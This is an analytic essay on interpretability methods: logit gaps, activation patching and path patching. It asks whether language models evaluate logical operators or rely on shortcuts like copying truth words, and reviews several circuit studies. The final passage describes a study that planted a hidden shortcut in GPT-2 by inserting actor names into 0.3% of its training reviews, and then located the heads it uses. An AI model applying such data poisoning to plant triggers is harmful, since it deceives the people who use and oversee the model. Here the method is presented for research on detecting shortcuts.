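GPT-2 handled the two kinds of opposite prompt differently. When the prompt said "true", it switched to "false" fairly reliably. When the prompt said "false", it often kept "false" as its preferred answer instead of switching to "true". Saraipour and Zhang mention this asymmetry but don't report the share of prompts with the correct answer, and the mean gap alone can't supply it. The following invented results all have a mean gap of about 1.21:

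| Illustrative gaps | Mean gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| +1.21 on every prompt | 1.21 | 100% |
| +3.0 when the prompt says "true", −0.58 when it says "false" | 1.21 | 50% |
| +8.0 on a quarter of the prompts, −1.05 on the rest | 1.21 | 25% |

In the second row, the model outputs "false" every time. It has a constant bias of 1.79 toward that word. The truth value in the prompt shifts its logits by 1.21 in the correct direction, which is too little to change the answer, so the model scores no better than one whose output doesn't depend on the prompt.

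If True and False are equally common as correct answers, a model with only a constant preference for one of them has a mean gap of zero. GPT-2's mean gap of 1.2123 is therefore evidence that the truth value in the prompt moved the logits in the correct direction on average. The mean doesn't show how often they moved far enough to give the correct answer the higher logit. Reporting the share of positive gaps separately for prompts where the answer is True and prompts where it is False would show this without running the model again.

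### Other word pairs and larger models

Saraipour and Zhang also replaced "true" and "false" with four other word pairs. They compared the full model with the two circuits they had found for "true" and "false".

| Word pair | Simple, full model | Simple, circuit | Opposite, full model | Opposite, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| good / bad | 1.77 | 1.99 | 2.12 | 1.71 |
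| positive / negative | 0.70 | 1.16 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| correct / incorrect | 2.12 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| right / wrong | 2.03 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

They see this as strong evidence of a reasoning mechanism that transfers between word pairs. The mean gaps are all positive, but on opposite prompts with "positive" and "negative", the circuit's gap is only a third of the full model's. Heads that copy or suppress whatever word is present would also work with many word pairs, so the transfer isn't evidence for reasoning over these simpler explanations. In the first row, the opposite circuit also has a slightly larger gap than the full model, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% in the main text.

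The results for larger models are less regular:

| Model | Simple | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.86 | 1.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 2.61 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −0.44 | −0.18 |

GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen3 had a larger gap on opposite prompts, where the answer was absent from the prompt, than on simple prompts, where they only needed to repeat a word. A general tendency to avoid repeating the truth word could explain this, since it would lower the gap on simple prompts and raise it on opposite ones. LLaMA preferred the wrong word on average in both tasks.

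The mechanism also differed. In most of the larger models, the most important heads for opposite prompts were not negative heads. Pythia was the exception, but it was also the only model whose feedforward blocks were unimportant for that task. GPT-2 small's combination of negative heads and feedforward blocks therefore doesn't generalize, even to other models with under two billion parameters.

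## What a logit gap can and cannot show about shortcuts

Suppose an investigator measures the logit gap on two groups of items that need the same logic. The prompts in one group contain explicit truth words, as in "True and False is". In the other group, simple facts replace the truth words, as in "(Paris is in France) and (Paris is in Spain) is". The average gap turns out to be larger in the first group. The investigator might then argue as follows:

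1. The gap is larger where explicit True and False tokens are available.
2. Operator evaluation would not produce this difference, because the truth table is the same for both groups.
3. The model is therefore using the tokens instead of evaluating the operator.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the model. GPT-2 small's mean gap was 1.86 when the prompt contained the right truth word and 1.21 when it contained only the wrong one, but in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen3 the gap was larger when the prompt contained only the wrong word. Saraipour and Zhang, who measured these gaps, don't treat either result as evidence of a shortcut.

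The second premise is weaker. A model needs the operands before it can apply "and", and it may be less certain of a value it has to recall than of one it can read. That uncertainty would carry over to the answer, so even a model that always evaluated the operator would probably show a larger gap with explicit truth words. The conclusion also wrongly treats using the truth words as an alternative to evaluating the operator, since the truth words in "True and False" are the operands.

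The difference in gaps is evidence for a shortcut only as far as it is likelier under the shortcut than under the rival explanations. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

A larger logit gap on items with truth words is weak evidence of a shortcut, because several rival explanations predict it too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a shortcut and one rival start out equally probable, and a shortcut would produce the larger gap 90% of the time. If the rival would produce it 75% of the time, seeing the gap raises the probability of a shortcut only from 50% to about 55%. The probability would rise to 90% if the rival produced the gap only 10% of the time.

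### Rival explanations of a larger gap

Items with explicit truth words are usually shorter and easier. "True and False is" takes one operation, while the version about Paris also requires knowing two facts. Even a test set with a single format can mix levels of difficulty. Chen and colleagues used problems that include 9,523 pairs the model can answer directly from the stated facts and 10,477 for which it must first derive an intermediate value. A fair comparison of gaps would use items from only one of these levels.

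If a conflict item is simply too hard, the model has to guess, so the gap should be near zero and accuracy near 50%. If the model is copying, the gap should be below zero and accuracy below 50%. A score below chance is evidence of a systematic error, but that error need not be copying. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a 2026 study of whether models track what characters believe, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the prompt mentioned only one colour, so that copying was enough, and 28% when it mentioned two. Guessing between the two colours would have scored 50%. The study attributes the low score to a tendency to answer with the actual state of the world instead of the character's belief.

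Familiarity could also explain a larger logit gap. Programming tutorials contain many lines like "True and False" followed by the answer, but few that join two facts about Paris in brackets. A familiar format may make a model more confident whichever method it uses. If so, the gap should grow on both agreement and conflict items, whereas copying should raise it on agreement items and lower it on conflict items.

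A constant preference for one label cancels out of the mean logit gap only if True and False are correct equally often. For example, if the preference adds 1 to the True logit on every item, a group in which 75% of the correct answers are True will have a mean gap 0.5 higher than a balanced group's, even though the model treats both groups identically.

Such a preference can exist before the model has processed the prompt. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in LLaDA-Base, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, the labels "true" and "false" were already far apart at layer 0. This suggests a bias in the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from. In the same model, the labels "positive" and "negative" separated only in the late layers, so the bias measured for one pair may not apply to another.

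Logit gaps are also hard to compare between models because logits have no common scale. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 2.5 leaves every token's rank unchanged but makes the gap 2.5 times as large. This affects results such as Ahmad and colleagues' finding that the average gap was about 2.4 times as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3-8B. They averaged over spellings, but that doesn't correct for one model having larger logits overall. A larger gap alone therefore doesn't show that one model relies more on a shortcut than another.

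The last rival explanation is that the model both evaluates the operator and copies a truth word, with each process adding to the same two logits. Explicit truth words would then increase the gap wherever copying helps, but that increase wouldn't show that the model isn't evaluating the operator.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

An illustrative model makes this last case easier to analyse. Suppose operator evaluation always adds $o$ to the gap. Copying adds $c$ when the copied word is correct and subtracts $c$ when it is wrong. The average gaps on agreement and conflict items are then

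$$A=o+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad C=o-c$$

For copying the last truth word, 75% of the eight basic "and" and "or" items are agreement items. The mean gap over all eight is $0.75(o+c)+0.25(o-c)=o+c/2$, which many different combinations can produce:

| Illustrative model | Agreement gap | Conflict gap | Mean gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, o = 2 (evaluation only) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 100% |
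| c = 1, o = 1.5 (both, evaluation stronger) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 100% |
| c = 2, o = 1 (both, copying stronger) | 3 | −1 | 2.0 | 75% |
| c = 4, o = 0 (copying only) | 4 | −4 | 2.0 | 75% |

The mean gap is the same in all four rows, so it can't distinguish a model that never copies from one that only copies. Accuracy doesn't separate all the rows either, because any model with $o$ larger than $c$ answers every item correctly.

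Reporting the two item types separately solves the problem, since

$$o=\frac{A+C}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{A-C}{2}$$

For the third row, this gives $o=(3-1)/2=1$ and $c=(3+1)/2=2$. The ratio $c/o$ is also useful for comparing models, because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. With equal numbers of agreement and conflict items, the mean gap would equal $o$ and contain no information about copying.

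In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of cancellation on a different task, in which models predict the type of the next utterance in a dialogue. Each prompt included four labelled examples. In one condition, all the examples came from other dialogues. In the other, they could also come from earlier in the same dialogue, so the model might see the label of the turn just before the one it had to predict. Copying that label gives the right answer if the next turn has the same type and the wrong one if it doesn't.

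On transcripts of meetings, examples from the same dialogue raised the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct label by 2.58 when the type stayed the same. They lowered it by 0.55 when the type changed. Only 23.2% of turns repeated the previous type, so the weighted average is

$$0.232\times 2.58+0.768\times(-0.55)\approx 0.18$$

The average effect looks small, but the examples had a large effect on one group of turns. The direction of the effects was the same in all eight combinations of model, dialogue collection and sample, though four of the sixteen individual estimates were compatible with zero. Overall accuracy changed by −5 to +4 percentage points. Amini and colleagues recommend reporting both groups alongside the total.

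Disabling part of a model can also have opposite effects on the two item types. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) warns that a circuit's logit gap can be larger or smaller than the full model's. In the third row of the table, removing copying would lower the mean gap from 2 to 1 while raising accuracy from 75% to 100%. An investigator who looked only at the mean gap would conclude that copying had helped.

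### When the parts do not simply add

The formulas for $o$ and $c$ assume that evaluation contributes equally to both item types, and that copying helps on one as much as it hurts on the other. Amini and colleagues' results suggest that the second assumption can fail badly, since the gain of 2.58 was almost five times the loss of 0.55. However, they measured log-probabilities across a set of labels. Unlike logit gaps, log-probabilities have a ceiling, so the imbalance may be different for gaps.

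The two processes may also affect each other. GPT-2's head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers have predicted, so its contribution depends on their predictions. Most models also normalise the residual stream just before computing the logits, so a strong contribution from one part can shrink the effect of all the others.

The choice of items can violate the assumptions even if the contributions do add. Both conflict items in the basic set have one True and one False operand, while four of the six agreement items have two equal operands. If equal operands are easier, the copying estimate will include that advantage.

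The operator word causes a similar problem. Suppose, again as an illustration, that evaluation contributes 1, copying the last word contributes 1, and the word "and" pushes the answer towards False by 1.5:

| Item | Evaluation | Copying | Operator word | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and True | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| True and False | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| False and True | +1 | −1 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
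| False and False | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | 3.5 |

If "or" pushes equally hard towards True, the "or" items have the same four gaps in a different order. The agreement items average 2.5 and the conflict items average 1.5, so the formulas give $o=2$ and $c=0.5$, which are twice the actual contribution of evaluation and half that of copying.

Comparing individual rows gives the right values:

- Half the difference between "True and False" and "False and True" is 1, the contribution of copying.
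- Half the difference between "False and False" and "True and True" is 1.5, the contribution of the operator word. Averaging this with the matching "or" comparison would cancel any preference for one label.
- The two items with mixed operands average 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 for the operator word leaves 1 for evaluation.
- The two items with equal operands average 2. Subtracting 1 for copying also leaves 1 for evaluation.

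The last two calculations should agree if the contributions add and the list is complete. A large disagreement means something else is affecting the gap.

One such case is a model that adds up three equal votes: one for the first truth word, one for the last truth word, and one for False if the operator is "and" or True if it is "or". This model answers all eight items correctly. Its gaps for the "and" items, in table order, are 1, 1, 1 and 3. The two estimates of evaluation are then 0 and 2, so the check correctly shows that the list of contributions was wrong.

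The voting model also shows how labels such as "copying" can mislead. Each of its three votes looks like a shortcut, but together they compare the number of True operands with a threshold set by the operator, which is a correct way to evaluate a flat "and" or "or". An investigator who found the votes separately inside a network could wrongly report three shortcuts and no operator evaluation. No such set of votes can compute xor, for the same reason that one attention head can't, so xor items are a better test of whether a model combines its operands.

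Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. This filter makes sense for studying how a model gets answers right, but it would invalidate an estimate of copying. Every remaining conflict item has a positive gap, so $c$ must be smaller than $o$ however much the model copies.

### Two opposing processes behind one gap

Real models sometimes combine opposing processes in a single logit gap. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the name-completion task about Mary and John during the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. The correct answer is the name that appears only once.

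After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia 160M gave the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one in only 31.7% of prompts, and the mean gap was −0.753. By the end of training, the mean gap was +3.790. Nine other training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights all went through a similar period below 50%.

Dahiya and Blondin chose a set of attention heads that appeared to favour the repeated name, then tested them on new prompts. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with no repeated name. This raised the early model's gap by 0.804. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, which is good evidence that the heads were copying.

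The other process developed later. In the finished model, one head strongly lowers the logit of the repeated name. Early in training, that head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. In early versions of three Pythia models, replacing the corresponding head's weights with its final weights produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the gap by the end of training.

A gap near zero can therefore occur even when the model has a way to do the task, if another process roughly cancels it. Because the task uses names, it doesn't establish that models copy truth words in the same way. But it does show that copying can produce a negative gap, and that a later positive gap doesn't rule out copying heads.

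### Negation and a shortcut in the same model

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to propositional logic. They used pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Suitable answers are "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. The dataset has 162 questions, each in four wordings, making 648 pairs. Half the questions came from the researchers and half from GPT-4.

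Negation is useful here because its effect can't come from each word contributing separately. A model has to combine "not" with "amphibian" because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, "not" can apply to any concept and so provides no information about the answer on its own.

The test covered six base models of about 7 billion parameters, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. An answer counted as correct if its logit was higher than that of the other prompt's answer. The models scored between 91.8% and 96.5% on the prompts without "not", but only 45.2% to 57.6% on the negated ones.

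Accuracy near 50% might suggest that the models ignored "not". To check this, Zhou and colleagues measured how the logit gap changed within each pair. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog", or the equivalent for another question. Their sensitivity measure is the share of pairs for which

$$\Delta(\text{negated prompt})>\Delta(\text{ordinary prompt})$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is −4 for the ordinary prompt and −1 for the negated one. The answer to the negated prompt is still wrong, because "frog" has the higher logit, but the pair counts as sensitive because "not" moved the logits in the right direction. Sensitivity was between 95.1% and 97.8%.

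| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

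High sensitivity alone doesn't prove that a model computes negation. If "not" only weakened the association between "amphibian" and "frog", the logits would still move in the right direction in nearly every pair. Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement 500 times with randomly chosen answer words, and the average change was never as large. This rules out a general effect on all words, but not a weakened association, because random words have little association with the prompt to begin with.

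The last column of the table is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information. Attention in those layers could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. If "not" had only weakened an association, there would be no obvious reason for the restricted model to be right about two thirds of the time.

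The best starting layer was past the middle of every model, for example layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5. By that layer, accuracy on the ordinary prompts had almost reached its normal level. Zhou and colleagues conclude that later attention blocks contain a shortcut that favours words associated with the concept, whether or not the prompt negates it. They chose the best layer using the same 648 prompts, which probably inflates the gains somewhat, but accuracy improved in all six models. It was still well below the accuracy on ordinary prompts, so the shortcut doesn't account for every error.

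Disabling attention in shorter stretches of layers in Llama 3.1 helped separate the two processes. Disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy, and disabling it in much later layers had little effect. We would expect this pattern if the middle layers process the negation and slightly later layers counteract that processing.

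Zhou and colleagues also looked at which words the middle layers promoted, and found "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Another language model judged that at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. Words related to the original concept were among the most strongly suppressed in over 30% of examples. They infer that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original concept. Some of the matches behind the 80% figure could have occurred by chance, because the judge could choose from ten words in each of nine layers.

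Checkpoints from OLMo 2's training suggest that the models with accuracy near 50% were not guessing. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training and then recovered, while its sensitivity was already high at an early stage. Early Pythia models showed a similar dip on the name task.

In the illustrative model, sensitivity measures whether "not" has any effect in the right direction, and accuracy measures whether that effect is stronger than the shortcut. The same measurement works for truth tables: subtract the logit of False from that of True for "True or False is" and for "True and False is", then check that the result is higher for "or". Copying and label preference are the same in both prompts, so they cancel if the contributions add. The shortcut of answering from the operator word doesn't cancel, and only items with equal operands can expose it.

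Zhou and colleagues' percentages don't apply to truth tables. Each of their prompts has many suitable one-word answers, and the wrong answer is a word associated with the prompt that usually doesn't appear in it. In "not True is", the wrong answer is in the prompt. But the study is strong evidence that a model can process an operator and still answer wrongly because of a shortcut, a possibility that the argument from a larger gap leaves out.

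### Whether base models are attempting to answer correctly

GPT-2 and all six of those models were base models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to drawing any conclusions about reasoning from such models. Base models are trained to predict likely text, which is not always correct. A textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting the textbook accurately. They call this the instruction-following confound, because an investigator can't tell whether the model failed to reason or was only predicting likely text.

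A model can reach a correct conclusion without using logic. Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," it could pick the name that has appeared only once, "Sam", and copy the words that followed it earlier. This gives "Sam made dinner", which is valid. The same procedure gives a valid conclusion when the first sentence uses "and" or "if and only if" instead. But if the first sentence stays the same and the second is "Sam made dinner", the procedure gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

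Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 valid and 7,600 invalid prompts. For most prompts of both kinds, most models gave the conclusion that copying would produce. A few did so less often on the invalid prompts, but mainly because they garbled the sentence, for instance by writing that Ann had dinner.

Chan and colleagues also answer several objections to their position. One is that developers now include correctly answered questions in the text used to train base models, which blurs the distinction. They accept this but note that the same text still includes faulty reasoning, whereas developers select the later instruction data for correct responses. Another is that researchers can steer a base model to follow instructions. They agree that this may help if researchers check that it has worked.

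The objection is strongest against using a base model's wrong answers to show that it can't reason, and weaker against claims about which computation produced an answer. Operator evaluation, as defined here, requires the answer to depend on the operator and operands in the right way, regardless of what the model's training rewarded. Chan and colleagues' experiment relies on this kind of test, because its valid prompts are agreement items for the copying procedure and its invalid prompts are conflict items.

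The negation results also withstand most of the objection. The models completed over 90% of the ordinary prompts correctly, so the format was evidently enough to make them choose suitable words. The word "not" changed the logits in the right direction, and late attention worked against that change. This is true even if "frog" is a likely continuation after "not an amphibian" and therefore not an error by the standard of the models' training.

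Chan and colleagues are right that none of this necessarily applies to instruction-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues chose base models to avoid the effects of instruction tuning, which might weaken the shortcut, strengthen the processing of negation, or both. It would help to distinguish these possibilities if researchers ran the same agreement and conflict items on a base model and its instruction-tuned version and estimated $o$ and $c$ for each.

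## Intervening on the operator and the operands

To find out which internal activations produce a logit gap, an investigator has to change them and see whether the gap moves.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on a source prompt into its run on a base prompt. For example, the base prompt could be "True and False is" (correct answer False) and the source prompt "True or False is" (correct answer True).

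1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the base prompt and record the logits of True and False.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one attention head's output at the last token, with the saved one. The model computes everything after that as usual.
4. Compare the new logits with those from step 2.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. If Δ is the logit of True minus the logit of False, a common score for the patch is

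$$\text{score}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. For example, if Δ is −3 for the base prompt, +2 for the source prompt and 0 after the patch, the score is 0.6 and the two answers are tied. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) drop pairs of prompts whose logit differences are less than 0.5 apart, because dividing by a number near zero can make the score very large.

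Some patches work trivially. Replacing the whole residual stream at the operator's position before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt. Replacing it at the last position after the last layer copies in the other run's answer. Only patches between these extremes are very informative about the computation.

The direction of the patch also matters. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish sufficiency (whether an activation from the intact run restores the answer in an altered run) from necessity (whether an activation from the altered run destroys the answer in the intact one). Suppose two heads each bring the operator to the last position, and either is enough. Disrupting one then changes little, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both, disrupting one breaks the answer and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

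### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Path patching tests this by sending the changed activation only to a chosen receiver. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, describe it as three runs: one on the base prompt, one on the source prompt to save activations, and one on the base prompt in which only the receiver gets the sender's saved activation. The first receiver is usually the final logits, to identify the heads that affect the answer directly. Those heads then become the receivers in a second round, which finds the earlier components that feed them.

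To isolate a direct connection between two heads, the investigator has to hold the other heads at their original values. Nguyen and colleagues let them change, so their path scores show that one head depends on another, possibly through several components in between.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a patch transfers everything a model has computed about the operator from an "or" prompt into an "and" prompt with the same operands. The three main explanations predict these changes in the answer:

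| Operands | Evaluates the operator | Copies the last truth word | Answers from the operator word |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | stays True | stays True | False → True |
| True, False | False → True | stays False | False → True |
| False, True | False → True | stays True | False → True |
| False, False | stays False | stays False | False → True |

As with ordinary test items, only the rows with equal operands expose the operator-word rule.

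The logits can reveal a mixture of evaluation and shortcuts even when every answer is correct. In the illustrative model used earlier, evaluation contributed 1 to the gap, copying 1 and the operator word 1.5. Swapping "and" for "or" would then raise Δ by 5 on mixed operands and by 3 on equal ones. The answers would be right on all four rows, so only the shift of 3 on equal operands would show that the operator word has its own effect.

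Such a shift doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. The voting model shifts by 2 on every row, yet it evaluates "and" and "or" correctly by adding three equal votes. Replacing "or" with "xor" is a better test. Only the answer for two True operands should change, and no sum of separate votes can produce that pattern.

If the model is reasoning logically, patching the second operand of an "and" from False to True should change the answer only if the first operand is True. If the model copies the last truth word, the answer should change whatever the first operand is. If it answers from the operator word alone, the answer should never change.

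There is one more ambiguity. When both prompts have the same operands, a component that holds the finished answer behaves exactly like one that holds the operator. Source prompts with different operands tell them apart:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Answer if the component holds the operator | Answer if it holds the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False and False is" | "True or True is" | False | True |
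| "True and False is" | "False or False is" | True | False |

Combining "and", "or" and "xor" with all four rows of the truth table gives 12 prompts and 132 ordered pairs of different prompts. The two predictions differ in 60 of those pairs, which is plenty for a test.

### Rules, facts and decisions in Mistral and Gemma

*A Implies B* includes an operator swap, but only for its largest model and only on mixed operands. Its prompts contain four or six solved examples followed by a problem of the kind described earlier ("A or B implies C" and "D implies E", with A and D true and B false). The models answer a question about C with a short proof, and the study examines the proof's first token. In this problem, that token is "A", because A's truth determines the answer, so the logit gap is between two letters rather than between True and False.

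For Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the two-operand rule always uses "or". The main intervention changes the question from C to E, so that the proof should begin with D. Patching single heads, usually on 60 pairs of prompts, turned up four groups of heads in each model. In Gemma-2-9B they look like this:

| Group | Example (layer.head) | Main target of its attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11 | the conclusion of the queried rule (over 85%) |
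| Mover | 23.6 | the queried letter (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 26.12 | the sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 30.9 | the letter that should begin the proof (about 80%) |

The percentages leave out attention to the solved examples. To test whether 13 heads were sufficient, the researchers let them run normally and froze all the others at their activations from the altered prompt. The logit gap was 94% of its normal size, and a similar test on Mistral gave 98%. When they also froze any one of Gemma's four groups, the gap fell to 17% of normal or below, and for three of the groups the wrong letter had the higher logit. The feedforward blocks ran freely throughout, so the test doesn't show that the 13 heads are enough without them.

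Another intervention swaps the facts, making A false and B true. The correct first letter changes from A to B, and patching the fact-processing heads moves the logits accordingly. These heads evidently respond to truth values. But when the operator is "or" and only one operand is true, naming the true operand always gives the right letter. The experiments on the two smaller models therefore can't rule out a shortcut that ignores the operator.

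The experiment on Gemma-2-27B changes "or" to "and", or the reverse, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. When A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" should change the first letter from A to B, because B being false now makes the whole expression false. Heads 23.13 and 23.31 were sensitive to the swap. They attend to both the operator word and the queried rule, and they had the strongest direct effect on the decision heads. This is good evidence that the operator affects the choice of fact, and it counts against any rule that ignores the operator on these prompts.

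It is still only half of the test. The researchers left out equal operands because the proof would then have no unique first letter. If A and B are both true, for example, a proof for "or" can begin with either. They also describe the operands as true and then false in every prompt, so the rule "first letter after 'or', second letter after 'and'" would fit the results too. The model is unlikely to use such a crude rule in general, since its accuracy on the full set of problems is 86%. Asking for C's value immediately, without a proof, would make it possible to test all four combinations of truth values for A and B.

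### Eleven rule types and a changed fact

Chen and colleagues covered much more logic, using one-step and two-step problems with eleven kinds of rule, including De Morgan's laws and double negation. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. However, in 19,808 of their 20,000 pairs, the two prompts differ only in a fact. The other 192 pairs change the expression because no change of fact could alter the answer.

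One intervention replaced the activations of a whole block of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts. Replacing the expression removes the operator along with everything else in it, so the damage is some evidence that the model doesn't merely copy a fact, but it doesn't show what the model does with the expression.

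The other main intervention patched the residual stream from the original prompt into its twin, one token at a time. The largest effects were at the truth words in early layers, at the end of the expression in middle layers, and at the end of the question in late layers. Patching the operator's position had almost no effect.

The operator is the same word in both prompts, so patching its position can transfer only information about the changed fact that has reached that position. When the expression comes first, there is nothing to transfer, because the model processes the operator before the fact. The patching results therefore can't show that the operator hardly matters.

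Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads by role and disabled them by replacing their outputs with averages. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 heads that attend back to the truth words lowered the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect answer by 0.74. Disabling 64 heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. The roles were much less distinct in the other two families. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.2% to about 55% whichever role they targeted, and it stayed there when they disabled more heads. This would happen if the damaged model always gave the same answer. Mistral deteriorated sharply even when they disabled heads with no assigned role.

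The patching analysis used only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, which left 75.4% of problems for Qwen3-8B but only 35.1% for Mistral. This filter excludes a model that always answers True, but not one that copies the stated truth value. In "A is True, not (not A) is", for example, copying gives the right answer in both versions.

The experiments lack a control in which a fact changes but the answer should not, such as changing B from False to True in "A and B" when A is False. This control would also help interpret the finding that patching the truth words in late layers had a stronger effect for harder rules, with an average correlation of 0.449 across eight combinations of model and prompt order. If such patches also moved the logits when the fact did not affect the answer, copying would be the likelier explanation.

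### The CodeLlama circuit

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for a circuit for Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B. Their method, edge pruning, works on the connections between components instead of testing heads one at a time. It gives each connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and training pushes as many weights as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. A removed connection still carries an activation, but one taken from an altered prompt.

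CodeLlama-13B has about 3.9 million such connections, and the method kept fewer than one in 2,500 of them.

| | Connections | Accuracy, instructions only | Accuracy, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with instructions only | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with solved examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

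The accuracy figures slightly overstate how closely the circuits match the full model. The instructions-only circuit scored within 2.75 points of the full model under its own prompt, but gave the same answer on only 90% of items.

A small part of the circuit appears to evaluate operators. Head 8.16 attends from an operator to the token before it, which is the left operand or the bracket that closes it. Head 10.24 attends from the right operand back to the operator and reads what head 8.16 wrote there. Information about the operator and both operands could therefore be combined at the right operand's position. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads compute the expression's value, but say that confirming this would take careful interventions.

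The altered prompts had to have a different answer, but Bhaskar and colleagues don't specify whether they changed an operator or an operand to get it. Pruning also favors circuits that reproduce the model's output, however the model arrives at it, so if CodeLlama used a shortcut, a good circuit would reproduce the shortcut. The study showed that the method could handle a model of this size, but it doesn't rule out a token shortcut.

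### Circuits for written deductions

Nguyen and colleagues applied patching to five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4, as they wrote out each step of a deduction. They studied the points where the model has to pick a fact, decide whether it needs another one, or pick a rule. The altered prompts changed facts, rules, previously selected facts or the solved examples. None swapped "and" for "or". The closest change replaced a usable rule that had one condition with a rule that had two, so that the model should look for a second fact instead of stopping.

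Patching about 3% of the heads for each kind of decision restored nearly all of the logit difference when the model was picking a fact or a rule, and roughly 60–85% when it was deciding whether to stop. Disabling the heads for all three decisions, together with the heads that read the relevant facts and rules, reduced phi-4's score to 35.0% on one deduction benchmark and 41.0% on another. The model often still wrote in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Disabling random heads did much less damage, so these heads matter for deduction. The experiments don't test whether they treat "and" differently from "or".

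### What a shortcut looks like inside a model

It helps to compare these circuits with a case where the shortcut is known. Eshuijs and colleagues planted a shortcut in GPT-2 while training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the name of one of two actors into about 0.3% of the training reviews, with one name always in positive reviews and the other always in negative ones. In new reviews, the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%.

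Path patching, which replaced the actor's name with an unrelated name of the same length, identified three attention heads. Head 11.2 contributed most, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 contributed less. These heads attend to the actor's name and directly raise the logit of the associated label. A second round of patching showed that they depend mostly on the first feedforward block, which processes the name.

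Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as reaching a label before processing the whole review. The heads are in the last layers of the network, but the evidence they use comes early, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the activations at the name's position can't reflect anything written after it.

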